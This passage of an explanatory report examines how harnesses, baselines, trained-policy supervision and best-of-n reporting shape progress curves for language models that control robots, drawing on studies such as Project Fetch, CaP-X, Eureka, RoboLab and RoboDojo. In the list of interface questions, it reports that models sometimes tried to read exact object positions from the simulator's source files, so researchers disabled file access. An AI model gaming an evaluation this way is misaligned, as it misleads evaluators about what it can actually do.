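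The name of an interface can be misleading. "Joint control" could mean two quite different abilities, producing joint angles directly or writing code to calculate them. In some of these tests Astra was supposed to give joint angles, but in about 70% of cases it wrote code for inverse kinematics, a standard calculation that converts a desired hand position into joint angles. When Wu and colleagues prohibited this, success fell from 43.3% to 20%.

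To separate the contribution of the model from that of the harness, researchers can test both models in both harnesses. Suppose that they got these invented scores:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 50 |
| New model | 40 | 80 |

A curve that showed only the old model in the old harness and the new model in the new harness would jump by 60 points. But the new model beats the old one by 20 points when both use the old harness, and by 30 when both use the new one. Between a third and a half of the jump is therefore due to the model, and the rest is due to the harness.

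*VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of letting models control a robot arm. In the visual interface, a model could place a virtual gripper in a 3D view of the scene and inspect it from different angles before moving the real one. A plainer harness provided the same observations and controller, but every command took effect immediately. On six simulated arm tasks with ten trials each, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 38% of trials with the visual interface, GPT-5.6 Sol in 73% and GPT-6 Astra in all of them. With the plainer harness, the earlier models did poorly, but Astra still succeeded in 93% of trials.

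The visual interface therefore helped the earlier models a great deal but gave Astra only about four more successes in 60 trials. Astra also leads in the plain harness, so most of its advantage there must come from the model. That lead is much better evidence of a real jump between models than comparing Astra's 93% with Mythos Preview's 5.5% on Embody. Three of the six tasks come from the same LIBERO benchmark, so Embody's figure is clearly out of date as a guide to what models can do. But Hu and colleagues also provided 3D views and let the model name distant targets, so the gap between the two percentages reflects more than the difference between the models.

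Written help is part of the harness too. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reported that Astra succeeded in 46.7% of a varied set of simulated tasks without any training on robot data. But for each task, it received an illustrated description that another copy of Astra had prepared from a recorded demonstration. The prompt also explained how to check a grasp by lifting the object one centimetre. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of written advice separately, and found that detailed instructions raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 62% to 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 68% to 74%, which was less improvement than a better model gave.

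### Questions to ask about a curve's interface

*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) classifies interfaces by what the model outputs and how that output reaches the motors. This classification is a good starting point for reading any progress curve, and the experiments above raise several further questions.

1. What does the model put out, and what turns it into motion? If it writes a program, the functions that the program can call matter as well. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) notes that work on CaP-X, a benchmark for coding agents, revealed a trade-off between the convenience of high-level functions and the finer control of low-level ones.

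2. Does the robot wait for the model? If a simulator pauses, find out how many commands a second the task needs and how many the model can give.

3. What information does the model receive? Picture size, distances, headings, demonstrations and written advice can all change the score. File access can too. Hu and colleagues had to disable it because models sometimes tried to read the exact positions of objects from the simulator's source files.

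4. How many attempts does the model get, and does it see what went wrong before it tries again?

5. Did every model on the curve use the same harness and a comparable reasoning setting? If the harness changed, look for an old model's score in the new harness.

6. Did the baseline work under the same conditions? A program that had to balance a robot in real time did a harder job than a model whose simulator stopped before every command, so a higher score for the model would not yet be a fair crossing.

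## Check who built the baseline and how good it is

A model can pass a baseline because the model is good or because the baseline is poor. Suppose a student spends an afternoon writing a program for the drive to the kitchen that scores 40, and a specialist spends a month writing one that scores 85. A chart could label either score "human", but a model that scores 60 has passed the student's program and is still 25 points behind the specialist's.

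### What makes a baseline strong

Readers need to know both how skilled the builders were and how long they spent to judge a baseline. An expert with one hour may well do worse than a beginner with a month, because much of robotics work is running a program, seeing what goes wrong and changing it.

The comparison also depends on the tools and the number of attempts each side had. The model had an easier job than the builder if it could call a ready-made grasping function and the builder had to write one. Its job was harder if it had to submit its first attempt and the builder could run the program fifty times.

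Builders can also tune a program to the test. If they keep adjusting it in the corridor where it will be scored, it will score higher there than in another building. Choosing the best of many candidates by test score has a similar effect. Suppose 16 programs would each average 60 over many tests, but luck shifts each test score by about 5 points (one standard deviation). The best of the 16 will then score about 69 on average, but only about 60 on a fresh test. Tuning distorts a comparison most when only one side did it.

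Finally, a baseline can be frozen, meaning its program and score stay the same as new models arrive. This keeps results from different years comparable, but the builders had only the methods and tools available when they built it.

### Project Fetch: a comparison with novices

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, were randomly split into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with the team's own software, and finally with no person steering. Only one team could use Claude.

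The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. Neither team got the dog to retrieve the ball by itself. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model could not hold a physical controller, so the comparison covers only the programming tasks.

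| | Four tasks that both teams completed | Five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 min | Did not finish |
| Team with Claude | 181 min | 264 min |
| Opus 4.7 alone, three trials | 9 min 35 s | 12 min 7 s |

Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds (9.58 minutes) on the four tasks, so it was 361 / 9.58 = 37.7 times as fast as the team without Claude and 181 / 9.58 = 18.9 times as fast as the team with it. On all five tasks, the ratio is 264 / 12.12 = 21.8. These ratios match the published ones.

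But the ratios depend heavily on how one day went for two particular teams. The hardest part for the people was connecting to the robot. The team without Claude believed some incorrect claims online, rejected the easiest method, and had no connection by lunch. One member then kept working on the laser scanner until near the end of the day while the others moved on. If the 361 minutes include all of that, a large part of the total is one person's work on one sensor. But the organisers also gave the team a hint, without which it would probably have taken even longer.

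Anthropic acknowledges the small sample and points out that its employees use Claude every day, so those who had to work without it may have been more disoriented than other programmers would be. A roboticist who already knew this robot would not have had to search for a way to connect to it and might have finished that part in minutes.

Completion time also doesn't measure quality. The team with Claude took longer to write its program for steering the robot dog, but the program was better because it streamed live video from the dog. The other team's operator had to steer by occasional still pictures.

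The final task, retrieving the ball without a person steering, is the clearest example of why the choice of people matters. Opus 4.7 could move the robot behind the ball and line it up, but couldn't control the robot well enough to bring the ball back. The novices had failed in much the same way. A researcher with more robotics experience then wrote a program that succeeded.

On this task, Opus 4.7 and the novices had no successes, and the specialist did better. If the novices were the baseline, Opus 4.7's failure would technically count as a crossing because it matched their score. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could do the task with more time and supporting software, which may be true but is only a prediction.

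### When the builders had coding agents

Project Fetch also helps with a harder case, in which the people who set the reference had an AI model themselves. Before the first phase, the organisers checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, the model that the team with Claude would use, could do the tasks alone. It could not, and got stuck on connecting to the robot. The times on the four shared tasks are therefore:

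| Model available | With four people | Without people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 361 min | – |
| Opus 4.1 | 181 min | Failed |
| Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 9 min 35 s |

Opus 4.7 alone beat four people using Opus 4.1. This shows that a newer model can replace people working with an older one. To learn whether people still add anything, we would need to test four people using Opus 4.7.

The same applies to the Drone-Bench reference, which Andon Labs wrote with coding agents. Its five algorithms would probably improve if Andon Labs rebuilt them with newer agents.

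Let b(t) be the score that the same people would reach with the best tools available at date t, and let F(t) be the frontier curve for models working alone. If the people froze their baseline at date t₀, a crossing means that

F(t) ≥ b(t₀)

The people's remaining contribution is a different quantity, b(t) − F(t).

Suppose a team with coding agents scored 70 in 2025, and a new model scores 76 alone in 2026. The progress chart would show the model 6 points above the frozen baseline, but not how much the team would add by working with the new model. If the team scores 90 with it, people still add 14 points, which a company would lose by dismissing them. If the team scores 77, people add only 1 point.

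A model can rarely beat a baseline that people rebuild with that same model, because they can submit the model's program unchanged if they find no improvement. Their score will be at least as high as the model's as long as they can recognise the better program. The useful measure of progress against a rebuilt baseline is therefore how fast the gap between the two scores shrinks.

A frozen baseline is still useful for dating progress because every model on the curve is compared with the same target. But Claude Fable 5 passing four of Andon Labs' five algorithms does not show that the company's engineers had become unnecessary. To test that directly, the engineers could spend a week trying to improve Fable 5's programs.

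### CaP-X: a comparison with experienced programmers

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written programs with experts' programs on seven simulated tasks for robot arms, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg and handing an object from one arm to another. The experts were seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots.

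The researchers varied how much ready-made code the programs could call. In the four settings where a model writes its program once and gets no second try, the levels were:

| Level | Functions that the program can call | How it learns where objects are |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level, such as "find this object's pose" or "choose a grasp" | Exact positions from the simulator |
| S2 | The same | Camera and depth readings, with errors |
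| S3 | Low-level, such as outlining an object in a picture or calculating joint angles, with examples of their use | Camera and depth readings, with errors |
| S4 | The same as S3, without the examples | Camera and depth readings, with errors |

Fu and colleagues tested 12 models, the newest from late 2025, with 100 trials per task at each level. Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. More programs crashed at the lower levels, but the crashes explain only part of the fall.

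High-level functions contain much of the engineering a task needs. To place one cube on another, a program at S2 can call functions that return both cubes' positions and a suitable grasp. At S4, the program has to find the cube in the image, convert pixels to points in space, choose an approach for the gripper and calculate the joint angles. A high score at S1 or S2 is therefore partly due to the people who wrote the functions, as would be a model's win over a program that an engineer had written without them.

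Fu and colleagues avoided this by giving the experts the same functions as the models at each level. But the experts could run their programs, read the error messages and fix bugs until the programs were reliable, while each model had to submit its first attempt. The experts' programs averaged 88.5% success. At S4, newer models did better than older ones, but none reached the experts' baseline.

The effort behind the baseline varied by task. The experts spent a few hours on lifting or stacking a cube, but two to three weeks on each of peg insertion and the two-armed handover. Those weeks include time spent comparing functions and keeping up with changes in the underlying software.

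### An agent that matched the experts on four tasks

The researchers then built CaP-Agent0, a system that lets models correct their mistakes. It can call only low-level functions, but after each program runs, a second model describes in words what changed in the scene, and the system can write another program. In its strongest version, three different models each write three candidate programs at every turn, and another model call combines them into one.

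CaP-Agent0 did about as well as the experts' code, or better, on four of the seven tasks. The version with three models had these success rates:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100% |
| Stack cubes | 98% |
| Lift a cube | 97% |
| Restack cubes | 89% |
| Lift with two arms | 74% |
| Hand over between two arms | 20% |
| Insert a peg | 0% |
| **Average** | **68.3%** |

The system did very well on lifting and stacking, which the experts solved within a day, and badly on the two tasks that took them weeks. The experts' average also implies a large gap on those two tasks. If the 88.5% covers all seven tasks, then even with perfect scores on the other five, their programs must have averaged at least

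(7 × 88.5 − 5 × 100) / 2 = 59.75%

on the handover and the peg, where CaP-Agent0 averaged 10%. "Four of seven" is accurate, but it describes a system that is excellent at the short jobs and nearly useless at the long ones.

The comparison also favours CaP-Agent0 because the experts wrote a fixed script in advance, while CaP-Agent0 could look at the result and write new code. Fu and colleagues say they meant to compare carefully developed static code with an agent that recovers from errors as it works. That comparison is sensible for someone deciding which to use, but it is weaker evidence that the models program as well as the experts, since the experts could have built an interactive system too.

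In two household tasks, a simulated humanoid on wheels had to find and pick up a radio or a drinks can. The human-written program succeeded with the radio in 36% of trials and CaP-Agent0 in 56%, while both succeeded with the can in 72%. Robots often went so close to the radio that they lost sight of it, and CaP-Agent0 could move the robot to get a better view. But each task had only 25 trials, so CaP-Agent0's lead on the radio is five successes (14 against 9), and another 25 trials might easily give a different gap.

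Both CaP-Agent0 and the expert programs were also tuned somewhat to the test tasks. CaP-Agent0 has a library of nine extra functions, which a model extracted from successful programs that all 12 models had written for the same seven tasks. These functions do general geometry, such as turning a depth image into points in space or choosing a grasp from above, so they would be useful on other tasks too. The experts debugged their programs on the seven tasks. The tuning does not obviously favour either side, but both probably score higher than they would on new tasks.

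A training experiment in the same paper shows how much practice on the test tasks can raise a score. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, at first left out obvious steps, such as picking up the red cube before trying to place it. Researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on three of the tasks, using task success or failure as the reward.

| | Small model before training | After training | Experts' program |
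|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The trained model came close to the experts on the real arm, with a difference of two trials out of 25 on each task. It could also handle close variants, such as putting a tennis ball on a cube. But if it had passed the baseline, that would have shown what intensive practice on a task can do, and the result would not have been comparable to the score of a general-purpose model that had never practised.

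### CaP-Agent0 against trained policies

Fu and colleagues also compared CaP-Agent0 with three VLAs on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the LIBERO kitchen benchmark. LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects, or changes the instruction so that the robot has to move a different object. Two of the VLAs, OpenVLA and π₀, had average success rates that rounded to zero throughout. The third, π₀.₅, did better:

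| Task group | Objects swapped: CaP-Agent0 | Objects swapped: π₀.₅ | Instruction changed: CaP-Agent0 | Instruction changed: π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 22% | 17% | 18% | 1% |
| Goal | 26% | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| Spatial | 12% | 20% | 14% | 1% |

With objects swapped, π₀.₅ was ahead in two of the three groups. With changed instructions, CaP-Agent0 was far ahead, but mostly because π₀.₅ almost never succeeded. The paper attributes this to the VLAs having been trained on different instructions. CaP-Agent0's 17% success rate would be poor for most purposes, even though it beat a policy that scored 1%.

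The averages also don't show how differently the two systems' successes were spread across tasks. In the goal group with objects swapped, π₀.₅ succeeded in 88% to 98% of trials on four tasks and never succeeded on the other six. CaP-Agent0 succeeded at least once on eight of the ten, but in no more than 66% of trials on any task. Someone who needed one of the four tasks π₀.₅ can do would be much better off with π₀.₅.

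Many of CaP-Agent0's failures came from the software it called. When it used vision software to locate the alphabet soup, the software often identified the tomato sauce instead. An expert with weeks to develop a program for that task could have noticed the mistake and worked around it.

### Eureka: an early claim to have beaten experts

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) made an earlier claim that a model outdid human engineers in robotics. GPT-4 wrote reward functions for 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot. The baseline was the set of reward functions that came with the two benchmarks, which reinforcement learning researchers had written for their own tasks. According to the paper's summary, GPT-4's rewards outperformed the experts' on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%.

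The detailed results support a slightly weaker claim than "outperformed". GPT-4's rewards did better than the experts' or about equally well on all 9 tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 82.8%, so the 83% appears to include ties.

"Normalized" also needs care. For the nine tasks in the first benchmark, Ma and colleagues calculated

(M − S) / |H − S|

where M is the score with the model's reward, H the score with the expert's, and S the score when the policy trains directly on the final measure of success, with no further guidance. A value of 1 means equal to the expert. Suppose that S is 10, H is 12 and M is 14. The result is 2, twice the expert's gain. If H is 50 and M is 52, the same two-point lead gives only 1.05. An expert whose reward barely helped can therefore make a small lead look enormous.

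GPT-4's rewards came from a search that tried 400 candidates per task. The model read the simulator's code and wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained a policy with each. The system then gave GPT-4 the best one and a summary of how training had gone, and asked for 16 more. It did this for five rounds and repeated the whole process five times (5 × 5 × 16 = 400). The first rewards were worse than the experts', but those from later rounds were better.

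Ma and colleagues trained five new policies with each final reward, which should remove most of the advantage of one lucky training run. But the search had still selected those rewards using the same measure as the final comparison. The experts may also have had other goals, such as smooth or safe movement. In another experiment, a reward revised with written human feedback made a simulated humanoid run slightly slower than the best original reward did, but a large majority of 20 people preferred the new gait. An expert who designed a reward for that gait could therefore have scored lower than GPT-4 on speed.

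The experts had an advantage because the training settings had been chosen to suit their rewards, and GPT-4 had to use the same settings. GPT-4 also probably had not memorised the answers, because the benchmarks appeared at about the time its training data ended or later.

I would put the most weight on the difference in effort, but nobody measured how many hours the experts spent. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners called their own reward functions suboptimal. Eureka is good evidence that GPT-4 with a lot of computing could improve on published rewards, but much weaker evidence that it could beat a specialist given the same 400 training runs.

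*REvolve* (2024) put more effort into one of its three "expert designed" baselines than into the other two. For a simulated driving task, it took an expert reward based on established practice and searched exhaustively for the combination of weights that produced the best policy. For a humanoid and a robot hand, it used the standard rewards that came with the software. Passing the driving reward would therefore mean more than passing either of the others.

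### What happened to Eureka's baseline afterwards

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) reused the human scores from Eureka. This saves computing and keeps the target fixed, but a method that beats those scores in 2025 has only beaten rewards that experts wrote years earlier.

*Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) leaves out the nine tasks from the first benchmark, on the grounds that they have relatively few variables to work with and that Eureka already designed better rewards for them. Once models have comfortably passed a baseline, we learn little from further wins over it.

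By 2026, Eureka had itself become a baseline. *RF-Agent* (2026) kept the benchmark's human rewards but rebuilt the Eureka baseline, in the way described above, by running Eureka again with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It gave each automated method the same number of attempts. Comparing the new method on GPT-4o with Eureka's old GPT-4 results would not have shown whether an improvement came from the method or the model.

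*MLREF* (2026) also matched Eureka's total training budget, on 17 tasks, but it ran its own complete process three times per task and kept the best result. A reader would want to know whether Eureka's results were also the best of three runs, since otherwise the comparison favours MLREF.

Researchers have also found limits that the comparison with experts did not reveal. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that people have to supply the performance measure that guides Eureka's search. A model can therefore do well against experts on tasks with a clear score and still need an expert to provide that score. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examined tasks where success is rare and depends on completing steps in order. It identified several kinds of faulty reward, including code based on a misreading of the simulator's variables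 or functions.

### Fixed thresholds

A fixed physical threshold doesn't depend on how much effort went into building a baseline. An aerospace engineer used such thresholds in the other drone benchmark, which has almost the same name as Drone-Bench. In one task, a model writes a program that estimates a drone's position from infrequent satellite and motion-sensor readings, and the typical error must stay below 1 metre. In another, the drone must end up within 10 centimetres of its target. For full credit, the program must also work with a drone 10% heavier or lighter than expected.

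These thresholds stay fixed as coding tools improve, so a pass in 2026 means the same as a pass in 2030. But a low threshold is as easy to pass as a weak baseline. A third task requires a policy that steers by arrows in pictures, and it gives full credit for an average error of up to roughly 45 degrees. A drone that flew 10 metres with a constant 45-degree error would end up about 7 metres to one side of its intended line.

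The engineer also solved every task himself, most of them in about an hour, so the thresholds can be reached. Without his solutions, if no model passed, a reader couldn't tell whether the models were weak or the requirement was impossible.

The best source for a threshold is the job the robot has to do. A drone 30 centimetres wide flying through the middle of a doorway 80 centimetres wide has 25 centimetres to spare on each side, so its position must be right to within 25 centimetres. A program with an error of 60 centimetres would make the drone hit the door frame, even though it would pass the 1-metre test and might beat every hand-built baseline.

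## When the baseline is a trained robot policy

A trained policy is a neural network that has learned from robot data, often recordings of an arm that a person steered, rather than a program written by hand. Its score depends heavily on how closely the test resembles that data, so the same policy can be very hard to beat on one task and worthless as a baseline on another. In CaP-X, for example, the VLAs almost never succeeded once the researchers changed the instructions.

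A language model can also work with a trained policy instead of competing against it. A combined system may score well because the model is good, because the policy is good, or because each corrects the other's mistakes.

### Uplift over the policy

To tell these apart, a reader needs three scores on the same tasks: M for the model alone, P for the policy alone, and C for the two combined. The model's uplift over the policy is

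uplift = C − P

Suppose that M is 5, P is 80 and C is 60. The uplift is −20, so the robot's owner would do better to switch the language model off. A report that gave only M and C would be misleading, because it would show only that the combined system beats the model by 55 points.

A supervisor that accepted every movement the policy proposed would score exactly P. Negative uplift therefore means that the model interfered when it should have left the policy alone. How much this costs depends on the policy. Suppose a supervisor ruins a share *r* of the trials that the policy would have completed, and rescues a share *s* of those it would have failed. Then

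uplift = (1 − P) × s − P × r

This example pairs the same invented supervisor with three different policies, over 100 trials each. The supervisor causes failure in a fifth of the trials that would have succeeded without it, and success in half of those that would have failed.

| Policy alone | Ruined | Rescued | Combined | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 | 5 | 77 | −13 |
| 20 | 4 | 40 | 56 | +36 |
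| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | +50 |

With these shares, the uplift is positive whenever the policy alone succeeds less than about 71% of the time. If the policy alone scores zero, the uplift cannot be negative, because the supervisor has no successes to turn into failures.

### Embody: supervising MolmoAct

Berman and colleagues tested both ends of this range with the VLA MolmoAct. On the 40 LIBERO kitchen tasks, which MolmoAct had been trained on, its proposals helped every language model, but every combined system still did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. The combined systems kept most of MolmoAct's performance when the best language models supervised it, but lost most of it with the older ones.

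Mythos Preview was the strongest model, but as a supervisor it finished behind Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it too often replaced movements that would have worked.

The researchers then made three new tasks from scenes in the same benchmark. MolmoAct completed none of them in its own trials. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better, but only Mythos Preview completed a significant portion. Mythos Preview's readiness to override MolmoAct lowered its score on familiar tasks, but may have helped here because MolmoAct failed these tasks anyway.

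A single success on the new tasks is enough to put a model above the baseline. Each model had 36 trials, 12 on each task, so one success would be a rate of 2.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 14.5%. The interval is also wide for more successful systems. In an example from NVIDIA, a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, and the interval is 80.5% to 95.9%.

MolmoAct's score of zero is uncertain too. Suppose it also had 36 trials, and three of the combined 72 succeeded, all under supervision. If supervision made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the supervised trials about 12% of the time. With six successes, the chance falls to about 1%. A "significant portion" is therefore much better evidence than a single success, but three tasks from familiar scenes are a narrow sample. To learn whether MolmoAct contributed anything, we would also need the model's own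 score on those tasks, since it might have done as well without the policy.

Follow rates help here because every trial contains many decisions. Berman and colleagues counted a movement as followed only if the language model passed on all seven of MolmoAct's numbers unchanged. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed MolmoAct more than any other model on the familiar tasks but followed it much less on the new ones, so they had apparently noticed that it was failing. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed it at about the same rate in both settings, so their following it on the familiar tasks was not good judgement.

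This shows a skill that the success rates mostly don't reflect. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could often recognise a bad movement without being able to supply a good one. But the follow rate is a crude measure, because it counts a correction of a millimetre the same as sending the arm the opposite way. The language model could also give MolmoAct instructions, so it might steer the policy and still pass on every movement unchanged.

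### Newer models as supervisors

GPT-6 Astra seems to gain from a trained policy's help. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), it did substantially better when it reviewed and refined movements proposed by the VLA π₀.₅ than when it worked alone. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of gain, from 90% to 96.7%, when they let Astra refine a VLA's proposals. Both gains are differences between C and M, so they show that the policy helps the model but don't measure how much the model adds to the policy.

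The division of labour also affects token use. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra could correct what the robot was aiming for and get the gripper into position before π₀.₅ took over. Over 50 trials, this used 624.8 million tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes), or 12.5 million per trial, compared with 1.132 billion, or 22.6 million per trial, when Astra controlled the robot directly. The saving depends on how often Astra reviews the policy's work. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found frequent review resource-intensive, and recommends having Astra check longer sequences of movements at a time.

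Help with grasping now makes some models perform worse. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models optional routines that planned and carried out grasps and placements. The six weakest models gained up to 17.6 points, while the four strongest lost up to 7.5. A routine might retry a failed grasp several times and then report only whether it had worked, whereas a strong model that moved the gripper itself could see what had gone wrong. The routines used planning rather than a trained policy, but a VLA is at least as hard to inspect.

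### The RoboLab leaderboard

NVIDIA's *RoboLab* is a simulated benchmark for policies that learned from real robots and had no extra training in simulation. It has 120 tasks in which an arm moves objects around a table. These are selected entries from the leaderboard that NVIDIA maintains, as it stood in mid-November 2026:

| Entry | Type | Depth sensing | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
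| AMP1 | Language model agent | Yes | 2,579 of 3,000 | 86.0% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language model agent | No | 685 of 1,200 | 57.1% |
| Lakeside | Trained policy | No | 1,531 of 3,000 | 51.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | Trained policy (VLA) | No | 590 of 1,200 | 49.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | Trained policy | No | 515 of 1,200 | 42.9% |
| π₀.₅ | Trained policy (VLA) | No | 336 of 1,200 | 28.0% |

NVIDIA had paused new submissions while it revised the process.

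In the table, BiMind v0.5, FLUX 3 Action and Lakeside all beat π₀.₅, a well-known earlier policy. In each case one trained network passed another and no chat model was involved, so these results show progress in robot learning. Only the top two entries bear on general-purpose models.

AMP1 is almost certainly Apple's. The leaderboard doesn't list a company or model for it, but Bagherieh and colleagues, who work at Apple, describe a system called AMP1 that scored 85.6% on RoboLab with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Claude Opus 5.5. The leaderboard score is nearly identical to the Gemini result, which suggests that the entry used Gemini. SenseNova-RoboRSI uses GPT-6 Astra, according to the same paper.

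AMP1 is a harness in which the language model controls the arm by writing short pieces of Python code. The model takes in the camera images, chooses a series of gripper positions and a time to reach each one, and sends them to the harness. The harness calculates the joint movements and rejects any that are impossible or too fast. After the arm moves, the model checks the cameras again and decides what to do next. The harness has no ready-made skills for grasping, pushing or placing, so the model works these out during each attempt.

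### Is the comparison like for like?

The comparison isn't quite fair, because AMP1 had better information than the trained policies. It received colour pictures, error-free distances, the exact position of every camera, and the output of software that divided the scene into separate objects. Most of the policies had only colour pictures and the robot's joint readings.

Bagherieh and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time. With Opus 5.5, the success rate fell from 82.8% to 81.9% without the object software, to 81.1% without distances as well, and to 75.8% with colour pictures alone, which is still almost 25 points above Lakeside. Opus 5.5 made up for the missing measurements by comparing views from different cameras, which took more calls to the model (53.5 per attempt instead of 34.8).

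Whether a weaker model passes the baseline depends on which sensors it gets. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 51.6% with all sensors, slightly above Lakeside, and 10.7% with colour images alone. A chart of the full-sensor results would show Haiku 5.5 passing the baseline, but it does not pass when it gets roughly the same inputs as the policies.

The timing rules also favoured AMP1. RoboLab's simulation paused while the model was computing, and only the time the arm spent moving counted towards the limit, so the results don't show how slow the system is.

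The trained policies had learned from real images, which alone might make them do badly in a simulation. Apple's tests on a real arm largely resolve this concern. Bagherieh and colleagues designed 12 tasks and gave each system nine trials per task, starting from the same arrangement of objects. AMP1 with Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials (96.3%), FLUX 3 Action in 49 (45.4%) and π₀.₅ in 30 (27.8%). Although the tasks were different, the two policies' success rates were very close to their RoboLab scores, so there is no sign that the simulation put them at a disadvantage.

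Apple's choice of tasks helped AMP1. Several tasks require memory or working out an indirect approach, such as covering three cubes with cups and then uncovering the yellow one. FLUX 3 Action never succeeded on four of the 12 tasks. On the other eight, FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 49 of 72 trials (68%) and AMP1 in 70 of 72 (97%), so the gap is narrower but still large.

AMP1 could also have the harness restart the arm after a collision stopped it, while the same event ended a trained policy's trial. Without restarts, AMP1 succeeded in 94 of 108 trials, or 87%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the policies' results.

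The trained policies were much faster. All three systems put a cube and a banana into a bowl in nine trials out of nine. π₀.₅ took 26 seconds on average, FLUX 3 Action took 30, and AMP1 took 182, though its arm was moving for only 44 of those seconds. If a policy already does a task reliably, there is little reason to replace it with AMP1.

AMP1's advantage was greatest when the instructions were vague. On RoboLab, vaguer wording lowered FLUX 3 Action's score from 42.9% to 28.4% and π₀.₅'s from 28.0% to 15.2%, while AMP1 with Gemini lost less than two percentage points.

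The lead over the trained policies looks real, and too large for the differences in sensors and rules to explain. But it depends on the harness as well as the model. Another system, Astranomy, had the model choose one small movement at a time and didn't let it run code. On the same 30 RoboLab tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 25.3% of attempts with Astranomy and 84.7% with AMP1. Someone who had seen only the Astranomy result would have concluded that Opus 5.5 was much worse than the best trained policies.

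The 3,000 trials cover only 120 scenes, because every attempt at a task starts from the same scene. They measure AMP1's success on those scenes very precisely, but its success on new arrangements less well.

### When the ranking depends on the mix of tasks

A language model had already led a different leaderboard in September, by a much smaller margin. RoboDojo is a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a robot with two arms. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, working alone, with 40 trained policies. Astra came first and DM0.5 was the best of the policies, but their strengths were very different:

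| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long-horizon | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| **Average** | **22.48%** | **19.34%** |

DM0.5 did better than Astra in three of the five groups. Astra leads overall only because of the open-ended tasks, where DM0.5 almost always failed. Without that group, DM0.5 would have averaged 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. "Astra beats every trained policy" is correct for the overall average, but DM0.5 would be a better choice for a factory that needs precise assembly, although using neither would be more sensible.

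The lead did not last either. By 6 November, an entry called Q0-Preview had reached 68.9%. The top score on a leaderboard can change, so a claim to have passed the best policy needs a date.

Later scores for language models are higher, but they were obtained under different conditions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a score of 81.9% for Astra on RoboDojo, after Astra had studied the demonstrations that policies normally train on and was allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, so under the standard limit it would have scored about 27%, far below Q0-Preview.

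Letting the model study demonstrations is easier to defend, since the policies also learned from them. Practice can have a similar effect. Bagherieh and colleagues let a version of AMP1 with Opus 5.5 practice each RoboDojo task up to 48 times and keep notes and code, without changing the model itself. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. Q0-Preview scored 68.9%, so the same model was far below it before practice and well above it afterward.

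## Check whether the model passes once or every time

The leaderboard scores for robot policies are averages over all trials, while Drone-Bench's main curve shows only the best of ten simulations. Readers need to know how many runs there were and how the others went to judge what the best one shows.

### One pass in ten runs

If a model passes each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, it fails all *n* of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it passes at least one is therefore

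1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the chance that it passes all of them is pⁿ. With ten runs, this gives:

| Chance of passing one run | At least one pass in ten | Ten passes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 89% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

A model that fails four runs out of five still has an 89% chance of passing the baseline at least once in ten runs. Readers also can't tell from the best of ten runs whether a model passes half the time or nearly always.

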